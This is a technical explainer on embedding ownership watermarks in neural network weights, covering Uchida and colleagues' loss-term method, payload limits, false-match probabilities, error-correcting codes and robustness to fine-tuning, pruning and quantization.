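# Watermarking neural network weights to protect ownership: payload, imperceptibility and robustness

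## What a watermark in a model's weights is

A weight watermark is a message that the owner of a neural network writes into its weights to recognise a copy later. The message may be the owner's name in binary, or a serial number that is different for each customer. The idea comes from image, audio and video watermarking. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to neural networks and were the first to formulate the problem, which is to write a string of T bits into the parameters of one or more layers of a network without making it worse at its original task. They called the network that carries the bits the host network.

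### Weights, and why people copy them

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after another simple step. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. A model file is mostly a long list of weights.

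A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network examples and computes the training loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps until the network does its task well.

After training, the weights hold the result of all the data and computing time that went into them, so someone who obtains the file gets that result without doing the work. The architecture (how many layers there are, how large they are and how they are connected) is often public. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, an extended version of the 2017 paper, point out that two applications can share an architecture and a training method and still differ in quality because one had better data. They conclude that the weights are the competitive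 asset. Training costs have grown a good deal since 2017, when Uchida and Nagai's example of an expensive model was an image classifier that took several weeks to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

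*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which an owner loses control of a model. The first is a leak of a private model, by an intruder or by someone with legitimate access. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was Mistral's. He wrote that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version that was "quantised (and watermarked)", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. It is unclear from his wording whether the watermark was in the weights. The second is a breach of licence, in which the owner publishes the weights on conditions and somebody ignores them. Also in 2024, a team released Llama3-V, a model derived from another group's without credit,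 and withdrew it after a public dispute.

A copy seldom stays exactly as it was. People adapt models for ordinary reasons, and three of the adaptations matter throughout this subject:

- Fine-tuning is further training, usually on new data for a new task. It costs far less than training from scratch, and it can move every weight.
- Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, so that the model runs on weaker hardware.
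- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The program maps a layer's range of values onto a short scale of whole numbers, rounds, and maps back. A weight stored in 8 bits can take 256 different values, and one stored in 4 bits only 16.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced which models on Hugging Face derive from which in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. In February 2026 they counted 243,502 fine-tuned models and 124,908 quantized ones, against 61,386 base models. Another 270,177 were adapters, small trainable modules attached to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. The owner of a popular model can therefore expect most of its descendants to have been changed in one of these ways, whether or not anyone meant to disturb a watermark.

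### From embedding to reading a suspect copy

A watermarking scheme has five parts: a message, a secret key, an embedder, an extractor and a decision rule. The embedder is a program that uses the key to write the message into the weights, and the extractor is a program that uses the same key to read the bits back. The decision rule, which the owner fixes in advance, sets how closely the extracted bits must match the message for the watermark to count as detected.

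Suppose a firm trains an image classifier and licenses it to three companies. MPAI, a standards body that has drafted tests for network watermarks, calls the firm the owner, the three companies its customers, and the people who buy the customers' products end users. The owner generates a random key and assigns each customer a different message. It then embeds each message in a separate copy of the classifier. The scheme of Uchida and colleagues does this by adding a term to the training loss. Before delivery, the owner checks that each copy still classifies well and that the extractor returns every bit correctly. It then stores the key and the three messages securely.

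A year later, the owner finds a suspiciously good classifier on a download site and runs the extractor on the weights of the layer that should carry the mark. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the key is a table of random numbers with one row for each message bit. For each row, the extractor multiplies each weight by the corresponding number, adds up the products, and reads a 1 if the sum is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative.

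An example with three weights and two bits shows how this works. Let the weights be 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. With the key row 1, −1, 2, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the first bit is 1. With the row 1, 1, −1, the sum is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.4, so the second bit is 0. Suppose the thief fine-tunes the model and the weights drift to 0.25, −0.4 and 0.05. The sums become 0.75 and −0.2, and both bits stay the same because neither sum changed sign. The further a sum starts from zero, the more the weights can change before the bit flips. In the 2017 experiments, a typical key had 256 rows of 576 numbers. *LineageMark* (2026), a watermark for language models that pass through several developers' hands, still uses the signs of keyed sums.

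The extractor returns bits from any network with a layer of the right shape, marked or not, so the owner needs a decision rule. On an unmarked network, each bit is about as likely to be wrong as right. When Uchida and colleagues ran their extractor on a network in which they had embedded nothing, the bit error rate (the share of message bits read wrongly) was 53.1%. In a marked network, after they had set 80% of the weights in the marked layer to zero, the extractor misread 2 bits out of 256. An unmarked network would give about 128 wrong bits, which leaves ample room for a threshold. The decision is harder when an attacker has pushed the error rate up towards a half, or when the message is so short that an unrelated model might match it by chance.

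### What the owner can read, and from where

The owner in this story had the file and could use white-box reading, in which the extractor works on the weights themselves or on the internal activations, the intermediate values that the neurons produce for a given input. In black-box reading, the owner can only send queries to the suspect model and look at the answers. A black-box watermark is therefore a trained behaviour, such as giving certain secret pictures a wrong but agreed label. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, also distinguish static marks, which sit in the fixed values of the weights and always need white-box access to read, from dynamic marks, which show up only in the network's behaviour on particular inputs.

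The most obvious limitation of weight watermarks is that the owner needs the model file to read them. If a thief keeps the file on a private server and sells access through a programming interface, the owner has nothing to run the extractor on. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) notes this problem in arguing for marks that an owner can check by query. The owner would first have to obtain the file, perhaps through a court. However, white-box reading allows much more information, because a network has a great many weights to read from, whereas each black-box query yields one answer. Researchers have mostly used black-box marks to answer a yes-or-no question.

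With a zero-bit watermark, the owner checks only whether one known mark is present, using a program called a detector. With a multi-bit watermark, a decoder reads out a message that it did not know beforehand. Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022), in *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights*, insist that the key and the message are separate in both cases, although some zero-bit schemes use one string for both. The name "zero-bit" comes from counting outcomes. A system that first decides whether a mark is present and then reads N bits has 2<sup>N</sup> + 1 possible results, one for each message and one for "no mark". When N = 0, the only two results are "mark present" and "no mark".

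The firm with three customers could use a zero-bit mark to learn that the classifier on the download site descends from its own. With a multi-bit mark, it could also learn which customer's copy got out. Li and colleagues observe that zero-bit marks generally survive modification better, but that any multi-bit scheme can also serve as a zero-bit scheme, since an owner who knows which message to expect can compare it with the message extracted. Detection can miss a mark or raise a false alarm. If nobody has modified the model, the owner can eliminate misses by continuing the embedding until the mark reads correctly. False alarms occur in other people's models, which the owner does not control, so the owner can only estimate their rate and make it acceptably low.

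### Fingerprints, and marks in the output

A fingerprint is an identifying feature that someone computes from a model nobody altered for that purpose. The term is used inconsistently. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for everything that identifies a model, including watermarks, and in the older media literature it often means giving each recipient an individual mark. The first sense is the most useful for understanding weight watermarks because it separates what an owner put into a model from what would be there anyway.

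The fingerprinting method in *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) computes a distance between two language models from their weights alone, on a scale from 0 to about 1.57. A model that Ritch had fine-tuned for 100 steps was 0.0176 from its original. Ritch also compared two training runs of one small model, Pythia-410M, on nearly identical text. The distance between the runs grew from 0 at the first step to 1.55 at the last, close to the maximum. The measure therefore distinguishes models derived by copying from models that were merely trained alike, and it works even when the owner took no precautions.

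The main reason to use a watermark instead of a fingerprint is that a watermark can carry a message chosen by the owner. If three customers receive identical files, the files have identical fingerprints, so the owner cannot tell who leaked the model. The distance Spanner measures also doesn't show which of two related models came first. However, the owner must embed a watermark before releasing the model.

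Watermarks in a model's output are also different from watermarks in its weights. A text watermark slightly shifts the choice of words so that a program can later recognise a passage as machine-made, and it stays with the text when the text is copied. *SEAL* (2025), which proposes a watermark for language models, treats text watermarking as a separate field because it "offers no protection for the model itself". This is slightly overstated, since Xu and colleagues describe cases where a text watermark can also help identify a model. They classify methods by purpose, which seems the right test. Some text watermarks are trained into the weights, but their purpose is still to trace text, and detecting them does not involve reading the weights.

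Someone can also copy a model through its output, without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had done this to American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A student that starts from its own weights and sees only the teacher's answers copies none of the teacher's weights. A weight watermark can help identify copied files, but an owner worried about distillation needs some other protection.

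### From pictures to networks

In 2017, Uchida and colleagues took five long-standing requirements for a good watermark from the image-watermarking literature and changed two of them. Their comparison, slightly shortened, follows.

| Requirement | Watermark in an image | Watermark in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The picture keeps its quality | The network stays effective at its task |
| Robustness | The mark survives compression, cropping, resizing and the like | The mark survives fine-tuning, model compression and the like |
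| Capacity | Room for a large amount of information | Same |
| Security | Outsiders cannot access, read or modify the mark | Same |
| Efficiency | Embedding and extraction are fast | Same |

Capacity, or payload, still means the number of message bits. The meaning of fidelity changes the most. An image watermark must preserve how the picture looks, and any change to the pixels could harm that. A network's owner wants to preserve what the network does, since nobody looks at the weights. MPAI calls this property imperceptibility, a term carried over from images, and Tondi and colleagues call it unobtrusiveness. A mark is imperceptible in this sense if the marked classifier sorts pictures as well as an unmarked one would, however much its weights have changed.

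Weights can change a lot without changing what the network computes. MPAI's list of modifications includes swapping two neurons in a layer and making the matching swap in the next layer, which leaves the network's output the same. Pictures have no equivalent, since shuffling a photograph's pixels this way destroys the image. An extractor that looks for a bit at a fixed position can lose it after a swap that no user would notice. Uchida and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by averaging over all the filters in a layer (a filter is a small block of weights that scans the image), so that the order of the filters no longer mattered.

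A robust watermark in a model has to survive different changes than one in a picture. Models are compressed too, but by pruning and quantization, and they are fine-tuned rather than cropped or resized. Uchida and colleagues considered fine-tuning the most likely threat because users have their own good reasons to do it. Its effects are also harder to predict than those of anything normally done to a photograph, because the changes to the weights depend on the new data.

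Someone who watermarks a photograph has the clean original and can subtract it from the marked copy to see exactly what the mark changed. An owner who trains a network with the mark in place from the start has no clean version. Training a second network without the mark does not supply one, because separate training runs produce very different weights, as the two Pythia runs show. The owner can only compare performance. Uchida and colleagues did this with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The unmarked network misclassified 8.04% of the 10,000 test pictures and the marked one 7.97%. That is a difference of seven pictures, which is too small to conclude that watermarks improve classifiers.

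A network marked during its first training has no unmarked original. Li and colleagues say that the concept of an original does not apply to networks at all, but Uchida and colleagues also marked finished networks while fine-tuning them, and the MPAI tests begin with the tester handing over unmarked networks for marking. Anyone who has the original can subtract its weights from the marked ones, but the difference is a poor guide to how much the mark harms the network's performance. In another of the 2017 experiments, the researchers adjusted finished weights until the whole message was readable, keeping them as close as they could to their old values and ignoring the classification task. The error rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. Training with the mark in place had given the weights far more freedom to move, yet it had not measurably raised the error.

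Spare parameters make that possible. A large network usually has many more weights than its task requires, so many different settings do the job about equally well, and the embedder only has to steer training towards one that also encodes the message. Pruning gives a rough sense of how many weights are spare. Uchida and colleagues cite earlier compression work that removed between 42% and 78% of the weights in the convolutional layers of VGGNet, an image classifier. The spare parameters also let an attacker change many weights without ruining the stolen model.

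The room for a watermark is still finite, and its limits are usually pictured as a trade-off triangle with payload, imperceptibility and robustness at the corners. The simplest way to make a bit robust is to spread it over many weights, so that damage to a few of them does not flip it. The number of weights per bit is called the spreading factor. If the owner can spare 10,000 weights, a 100-bit message gets 100 weights per bit, and a 1,000-bit message gets 10. The longer message is therefore more fragile unless the owner marks more of the network or changes the marked weights more, and either may eventually hurt the network's performance on its task. Error-correcting codes add redundant bits so that a decoder can repair a few mistakes, but these bits also take up room.

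The triangle leaves out secrecy, which is easy to confuse with imperceptibility. A mark is imperceptible if it barely affects how well the model does its task, which a user can judge by running the model. It is secret if someone without the key cannot tell from the weights that it is there or where it lies. In a picture the two overlap, since a mark that spoils the look of the picture also reveals its presence. In a network, a mark can barely affect the task and still be easy to detect in the weights, as the 2017 experiments showed. One version of the key placed each bit in a single averaged weight. The error on the task was 8.21%, compared with 8.04% without a mark, so the mark was close to imperceptible. But many weights in the marked layer had grown so large that a histogram showed a second peak near the value 2, which would have made anyone who drew it suspicious. The random key, which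 spread every bit over all the averaged weights, left the histogram looking much as it did without a mark. Tondi and colleagues later argued that the demand for secrecy causes the conflict between the corners of the triangle.

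## Deciding how many bits the watermark carries

How many bits an owner needs depends on the claim the watermark has to support. An owner can support a simple claim of ownership by detecting one known message. Identifying which of 10,000 licensees leaked a copy takes at least 14 bits, because 13 bits give only 8,192 different messages. A digital signature, which only the owner can produce but anyone can check, needs many more. Common elliptic-curve signatures have 512 bits, and RSA signatures usually have 2,048 or more.

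In practice, both detection marks and serial numbers need more embedded bits than this, to make chance matches rare and to survive damage.

### The chance of a false match

Suppose the owner chooses a message of T bits by tossing a fair coin, fixes the key, and later runs the extractor on a model that never carried the mark. Each extracted bit matches the message with probability one half, independently of the others. Uchida and colleagues instead used a message of all ones and a random key. They drew the key's numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes each keyed sum as likely to be negative as positive, so the matching probabilities are the same.

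If the owner accepts only a perfect match, the chance of a false match is 2<sup>−T</sup> for a watermark of T bits. But an owner who wants the watermark to survive some damage must tolerate a share *a* of wrong bits, which lets more strings match and raises that chance. With four bits and one permitted error, the message and the four strings that differ from it by one bit all match, so the chance is 5 in 16, or 31%.

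For longer messages, there is a simple upper limit on the number of passing strings. Imagine a source that gets each bit wrong with probability *a*, where *a* is below one half. It produces any particular string with i errors with probability a<sup>i</sup>(1 − a)<sup>T−i</sup>. Among the strings that pass, this is smallest for those with the most errors, aT of them, where it equals 2<sup>−T·H(a)</sup>. Here H is the binary entropy:

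H(a) = −a log<sub>2</sub> a − (1 − a) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − a)

The probabilities of all the passing strings cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2<sup>T·H(a)</sup> of them. Dividing by the 2<sup>T</sup> possible strings gives the result:

chance of a false match ≤ 2<sup>−T(1 − H(a))</sup>

H(a) rises from 0 when the owner tolerates no errors to 1 when the owner tolerates errors in half the bits. At a tolerance of 25%, H(a) is 0.811, so each embedded bit provides only 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits of evidence. The table gives the bound for several tolerances.

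| Errors tolerated | 64 bits | 256 bits | Bits needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 9 in 10<sup>78</sup> | 20 |
| 10% | 6 in 10<sup>11</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>41</sup> | 38 |
| 25% | 2 in 10,000 | 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 106 |
| 40% | 28% | 0.6% | 687 |

The bound is somewhat pessimistic. Adding up the exact probabilities for 64 bits at 25% gives about 4 in 100,000 instead of 2 in 10,000. The bound also assumes that the key was fixed in advance. Someone who picks a key after seeing the weights can make almost any message appear.

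### Many suspects and many customers

These figures are for one comparison. An owner who checks M models against K messages makes M × K comparisons, and the chance of at least one false match is at most M × K times the chance for a single comparison.

Suppose an owner checks the 61,386 base models that Wei and colleagues counted on Hugging Face for a 64-bit mark, tolerating 25% errors. The expected number of false matches is two or three using the exact probability, and at most 14 using the bound. If the owner also has 10,000 customers, each with their own message, and checks every model for every message, a 64-bit mark is useless. With 256 bits, the chance of any false match in that larger search is at most about 2 in a million.

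The extra length is modest because the chance of a false match falls exponentially with T. At a tolerance of 25%, each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons requires about 18 more embedded bits. For an owner with 10,000 licensees, 177 bits is a more realistic length than 14. If each licensee gets a random string of 177 bits, the owner can check one suspect model against all of them with at most a one in a million chance of a false accusation.

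### Whether the coin is fair

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) directly tests this kind of arithmetic on a black-box mark of 50 secret queries, for classifiers that represent data as very long vectors. An unrelated ten-class model should give the agreed answer to about one query in ten, and the binomial formula puts the chance of 11 or more matches at 0.935%. In 36,000 trials per dataset with unrelated keys, the measured rate was 0.925% on pictures of handwritten digits and 0.966% on pictures of clothing. Both rates are close to the predicted one, but nobody can run enough trials to observe a rate of 3 in 10<sup>15</sup>, so for rates that low the owner has to rely on the bits being random and independent.

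The bits read from an unmarked model do not always behave like fair coin flips. *BlackMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) reads a message of 20 to 50 bits from a classifier's answers to specially altered pictures. When the paper tested six unmarked models for each dataset, some came very close to the owner's message, and one matched 49 of 50 bits. Fair coin flips would do that about once in 20 trillion tries. The likely reason is that the correct bit corresponded to the picture's original class, so any classifier that the alteration failed to fool gave the correct bit. An extractor that applies a random key to the weights avoids this problem, because being good at the task does not help a model match the key.

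Smaller biases matter too. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026), on video generators, cites earlier findings that some bit positions in unmarked generative models lean towards 0 or 1, though in its own experiments this did not make verification unreliable. A message chosen by coin tosses protects the owner against this bias, whereas a company name in binary does not. Another remedy is to replace the one half in the formula with r, the probability that an unmarked model matches a bit, as in *ActiveMark* (2025), a watermark for image models. If unmarked models matched 60% of the bits instead of half, the bound for 256 bits at a 25% tolerance would rise from 3 in 10<sup>15</sup> to 3 in a million.

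### The acceptance thresholds that published schemes use

Researchers differ widely on what share of the bits must match. *NWaaS* (An, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists five thresholds between 61% and 85%, mostly for marks in the output of image generators. *WGLE* (Li and Liu, 2025) requires 75% of 200 bits for a black-box mark in graph neural networks, which work on data made of linked nodes. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) requires 88.28% of 256 bits for a mark in the weights, while Chen and colleagues require 100%. The last column of the table gives the chance of a false match if every bit were a fair coin.

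| Scheme | Bits | Share that must match | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 256 | 88.28% | 1 in 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 | 100% | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Li and Liu | 200 | 75% | less than 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Image-generator mark listed by An and colleagues | 200 | more than 69% | 2 in 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Image-generator mark listed by An and colleagues | 100 | more than 61% | 1 in 100 |

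The percentage of matching bits means little without the length of the message. If a test requires 61% of the bits to match, about one unmarked model in 100 would pass on a 100-bit message, which is far too many to support an accusation. On a 1,000-bit message, the same test would give a false match about once in 10<sup>12</sup> comparisons.

A very strict threshold can also cause a valid ownership claim to fail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker only has to disturb one bit to defeat their proof of ownership. Yao and colleagues chose their threshold to keep a forger's chance of success below 2<sup>−128</sup>, a conventional standard in cryptography (their formula actually gives about 2<sup>−126</sup>, which makes no practical difference). A threshold that strict makes sense against a forger who can try billions of keys, but it is much stricter than necessary for an owner who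 can prove that the key is older than the dispute. In one of their experiments, an attack left a competing scheme with 78.9% of its 256 bits intact. This is below their 88.28% threshold, but an unmarked model would match that many bits by chance less than once in 10<sup>20</sup> comparisons.

It seems better to choose an acceptable false-match rate first and work out the percentage from it. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. The marked version of Mistral-7B, a language model, passed comfortably at a permitted rate of one in a million but narrowly failed at one in 100 million.

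Testing on real models is still worthwhile, but it cannot confirm very low false-accusation rates. Li and Liu tested their scheme on 100 independently trained models and found no false accusations, which only rules out error rates above about 3%. They base their threshold mainly on the calculation, and they warn that messages with shared parts, such as a fixed prefix or similar timestamps, need a higher threshold.

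### Error-correcting codes

An owner who already knows the message can count the errors, but with a serial number, one wrong bit makes the owner identify the wrong customer. If each bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, a 14-bit serial number without error correction is read correctly only 23% of the time.

The simplest error-correcting code repeats every bit and takes a majority vote. With five copies, a bit is lost only if at least three copies are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 0.9%, and the whole number survives 89% of the time. This uses 70 embedded bits to carry 14. BCH codes, a standard family that computes each redundant bit from many message bits, are more efficient. One carries 16 message bits in 63 embedded bits and repairs up to 11 errors anywhere in the string, so the whole message survives 98% of the time at the same 10% error rate.

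Correcting a few wrong bits takes little redundancy. Uchida and colleagues found 2 wrong bits out of 256 after heavy pruning and suggested correcting them with a BCH code. A 255-bit BCH code that corrects any two errors uses 16 bits for redundancy and leaves 239 for the message. When many bits are wrong, any code needs much more redundancy. In *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply a basic limit from information theory. If a share e of L embedded bits is wrong, the watermark can reliably carry at most L(1 − H(e)) message bits. At 25% errors, 256 embedded bits carry at most 48. The factor 1 − H(e) also appears in the false-match formula, for a related reason. Each message needs its own region of nearby strings, and correcting more errors requires larger regions.

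The same paper proposes a way to reduce errors without embedding more bits. The person checking the model makes small random changes to its weights, reads the message after each change, and takes a majority vote on every bit. Without these changes, every reading would contain the same errors. They help because an attacker who wants to keep the model useful tends to stop as soon as the message becomes unreadable, so slightly different weights may still yield the correct message.

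Error correction also makes false accusations more likely, because the decoder repairs random strings as readily as damaged messages. With the 63-bit code and 10,000 serial numbers in use, about one unmarked model in 1,200 would decode to some customer's number. A decoder that always returns the nearest number would accuse somebody every time. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), a scheme for language models made of many specialised sub-networks, therefore follows the decoding with a separate authentication test to exclude unmarked models. (Licensees who combine their copies to hide who leaked them call for a different kind of code.)

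### How many bits fit in a layer

Uchida and colleagues tested the limit by embedding messages of 256 to 2,048 bits in three layers of the same classifier. After averaging over the filters, these layers had 576, 1,152 and 2,304 weights to carry the message. Each cell below gives the classifier's error on the test pictures and then the embedding loss, which measures how far the keyed sums are from clearly giving the right bits. The unmarked network had an error of 8.04% and an embedding loss of 1.066 for a 256-bit message.

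| Message | 576 weights | 1,152 weights | 2,304 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 7.97%; 0.0005 | 7.98%; 0.0007 | 7.92%; 0.011 |
| 512 bits | 8.47%; 0.0008 | 8.22%; 0.0008 | 7.84%; 0.013 |
| 1,024 bits | 8.43%; 0.067 | 8.12%; 0.0015 | 7.84%; 0.015 |
| 2,048 bits | 8.17%; 0.535 | 8.93%; 0.037 | 7.75%; 0.031 |

The embedding loss jumps when the watermark has more bits than the layer has weights. In the smallest layer, the loss rose about 80-fold between 512 and 1,024 bits, and in the middle layer it rose about 24-fold between 1,024 and 2,048. The largest layer always had more weights than bits and showed no jump. The test error is less informative. It reached 8.93% in the middle layer when bits outnumbered weights, but in the smallest layer it was lower with 2,048 bits than with 512, probably because training largely failed to embed the 2,048-bit message and so disturbed the task less.

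Uchida and colleagues attribute the jump to the problem becoming overdetermined, with more conditions than adjustable weights. Each message bit requires one keyed sum to have a particular sign. If there are no more bits than weights, a random key lets the sums take any values, so some setting of the weights produces each possible message. With more bits than weights, the sums depend on one another. For example, if one weight w carries two bits and the key rows are 1 and −2, the sums are w and −2w. These cannot both be negative, so the message 00 is impossible.

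"Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks" concludes that a message should have fewer bits than the layer has averaged weights. This rule is sensible but not a sharp limit, because the extractor needs only the sign of each sum. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that, with a random key, a suitable setting of the weights almost certainly exists until the number of bits approaches twice the number of weights. The paper's results fit this well. The only case beyond that point, 2,048 bits in 576 weights, has by far the highest loss. The two cases with between one and two bits per weight have moderate losses, which suggests that the message may fit, but with sums so close to zero that slight damage to the weights would flip their signs.

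Longer messages can worsen a network's performance even well below the limit. Li and Liu embedded 20, 100, 200 and 500 bits in their graph networks and measured the test loss, which rises when a network makes more errors or becomes less confident in its correct answers. In one network, the loss rose from 0.51 with 20 bits to 0.63 with 200, and stayed there with 500. But the loss did not always rise with message length, as another network did worse with 100 bits than with 200.

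An owner who needs to embed more bits can mark several layers or skip the averaging. The smallest layer in the 2017 test had 36,864 weights, 64 times the 576 values left after averaging to carry the message. Uchida and colleagues also suggested replacing the keyed sums with a small neural network as the extractor, which would remove the limit imposed by simple sums.

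## Embedding the watermark through the training loss

Uchida and colleagues add a term to the training loss that is large when the extractor would misread the watermark bits and small when it would read them clearly. Training reduces this term together with the task loss, so the final weights both perform the task and carry the message. Yao and colleagues describe this method as the foundation of the weight-based schemes that followed.

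### The watermark term

The owner first chooses a layer to mark. Uchida and colleagues used convolutional layers because people who fine-tune a network often discard the fully connected layers at its end. Nagai and colleagues consider a layer near the input a good choice, since fine-tuning probably changes its weights less and a new task seldom requires changing its structure. They also advise keeping both the choice of layer and the key secret.

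The smallest layer in the 2017 experiments has 64 filters with 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights each. The embedder averages the 64 filters position by position, which gives a list w of 576 averaged weights. With X for the table of key numbers, the keyed sum for bit j is

s<sub>j</sub> = X<sub>j1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>j2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + … + X<sub>jM</sub>w<sub>M</sub>

where M is the number of averaged weights. The sign of this sum decides the bit.

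A training program cannot use this rule directly. It works by finding out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and a slight change usually leaves the bit exactly as it was. Uchida and colleagues therefore replace the sharp rule with the sigmoid function during embedding:

y<sub>j</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s<sub>j</sub></sup>)

The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the sum is zero, so y<sub>j</sub> behaves like a probability that the bit is 1. The watermark term is the binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly such probabilities fit the right answers. With b<sub>j</sub> for the bit that the owner wants, it is

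E<sub>R</sub> = −Σ<sub>j</sub> [b<sub>j</sub> log y<sub>j</sub> + (1 − b<sub>j</sub>) log(1 − y<sub>j</sub>)]

For each bit only one half of the bracket counts. A bit that should be 1 contributes −log y<sub>j</sub>, which is close to zero when y<sub>j</sub> is close to 1 and grows without limit as y<sub>j</sub> approaches 0. The program then minimises

E = E<sub>0</sub> + λE<sub>R</sub>

where E<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary loss for the task and λ is a positive number that the owner chooses. Uchida and colleagues set it to 0.01.

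Extra loss terms like this one, called regularizers, are routine in training. The most common, weight decay, penalises large weights. The watermark term has the same form as the loss of a very simple classifier. Such a classifier normally learns its multipliers from fixed inputs, but here the multipliers in X are fixed and training changes the inputs, w.

### One bit worked by hand

If the averaged weights are w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, −0.3) and the key row is (1, −1, 0.5, 2), the keyed sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the extracted bit is 0. The sigmoid of −0.1 is 0.475, so if the owner wants a 1, the loss for this bit is −log 0.475 = 0.744.

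The slope of this loss with respect to the sum is y − b = 0.475 − 1 = −0.525. Each weight enters the sum multiplied by its key number, so the slope for a weight is −0.525 times that number. A gradient step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of this slope from the weight, which adds 0.0525 times the key number.

| Weight before | Key number | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | +0.0525 | 0.2525 |
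| −0.1 | −1 | −0.0525 | −0.1525 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.0263 | 0.4263 |
| −0.3 | 2 | +0.1050 | −0.1950 |

The new sum is about 0.23, so the bit is now read as 1, although no weight has changed sign. A second step takes the sum to about 0.5. The steps shrink as the sum grows, because y gets closer to 1, but they never stop, so training keeps widening the margin after the bit is correct.

In general, one step changes the sum by the product of the step size, b − y, and the sum of the squared key numbers (here 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 4 = 6.25).

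In real training, the task loss moves the weights too, and all 256 key rows act on the same weights. The steps are also much smaller. With λ at 0.01 and the learning rate (the step size) at its starting value of 0.1, the watermark's step is 0.001, and averaging over 64 filters divides its effect by 64. But the squares of 576 random key numbers add up to about 576 instead of 6.25, so a sum near zero moves by about 0.0045 per step at first. The network took about 156,000 steps, so these small changes had plenty of time to add up.

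### Single weights, differences and random projections

Uchida and colleagues compared three ways of filling in the key. The simplest has a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so each bit depends on one averaged weight. The second has one 1 and one −1 in each row, so each bit depends on the difference between two averaged weights. The third draws every number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so every bit depends on every averaged weight. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with each key and a 256-bit message, and the extractor read every bit correctly in all three networks. The loss in the table appears to be an average per bit.

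| Key | Test error | Embedding loss | Weights in the marked layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 8.04% | – | – |
| Single weight | 8.21% | 0.124 | Second peak near 2 |
| Difference of two | 8.37% | 0.062 | Most weights pushed away from zero, in both directions |
| Random projection | 7.97% | 0.0005 | Much as without a watermark |

The differences in test error are too small to show which key is best. With the worst key, the network made 33 extra mistakes in 10,000 pictures, a gap that could easily arise by chance between two training runs. The embedding loss and the shape of the weight distribution are much better reasons to prefer the random key.

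Uchida and colleagues conclude that a bit is hard to embed directly in one weight or in a difference between two weights. The rule from the worked example explains why. The squared key numbers add up to 1 for a single weight, 2 for a difference and about 576 for a random row, so with the same λ a random projection moves hundreds of times faster. With the published learning rates and momentum (a setting that speeds up repeated steps in one direction), and ignoring the task, the rule gives a value of about 2.1 at the end of training for a single averaged weight that starts at 0. The second peak appeared almost exactly there. The bit was still not fully embedded when training stopped, but the one weight that carried it was already conspicuous.

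With a random key, no weight has to change much. To raise one sum by 2, each of the 576 averaged weights needs to move by only about 0.0035 times its key number. Embedding 256 bits together takes larger shifts because the rows interfere with one another, but the shifts are still spread over the whole layer.

### The first results

An owner cannot always mark a network during its first training, so Uchida and colleagues also tested the method on networks that were already trained. In one test, they trained the network again with the watermark term, which would let an owner put a different message in each customer's copy. In the other, they did the same but replaced the correct labels with the network's own predictions. This would suit a sales platform that marks models for their owners and has no labelled data.

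| Situation | Second training without the mark | Second training with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, trained again on CIFAR-10 | 7.66% | 7.70% |
| Caltech-101 network, trained again on CIFAR-10 | 7.93% | 7.94% |
| CIFAR-10 network, trained again on its own predictions | 7.86% | 7.75% |

Caltech-101 is a set of pictures of objects in 101 categories. In every case, the marked network made about as many errors as a network given the same second training without a mark. But when the researchers retrained the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-10, the second training was as long as the first and restarted at the full learning rate of 0.1, so the result does not show that an owner can mark each customer's copy with only a few extra training steps.

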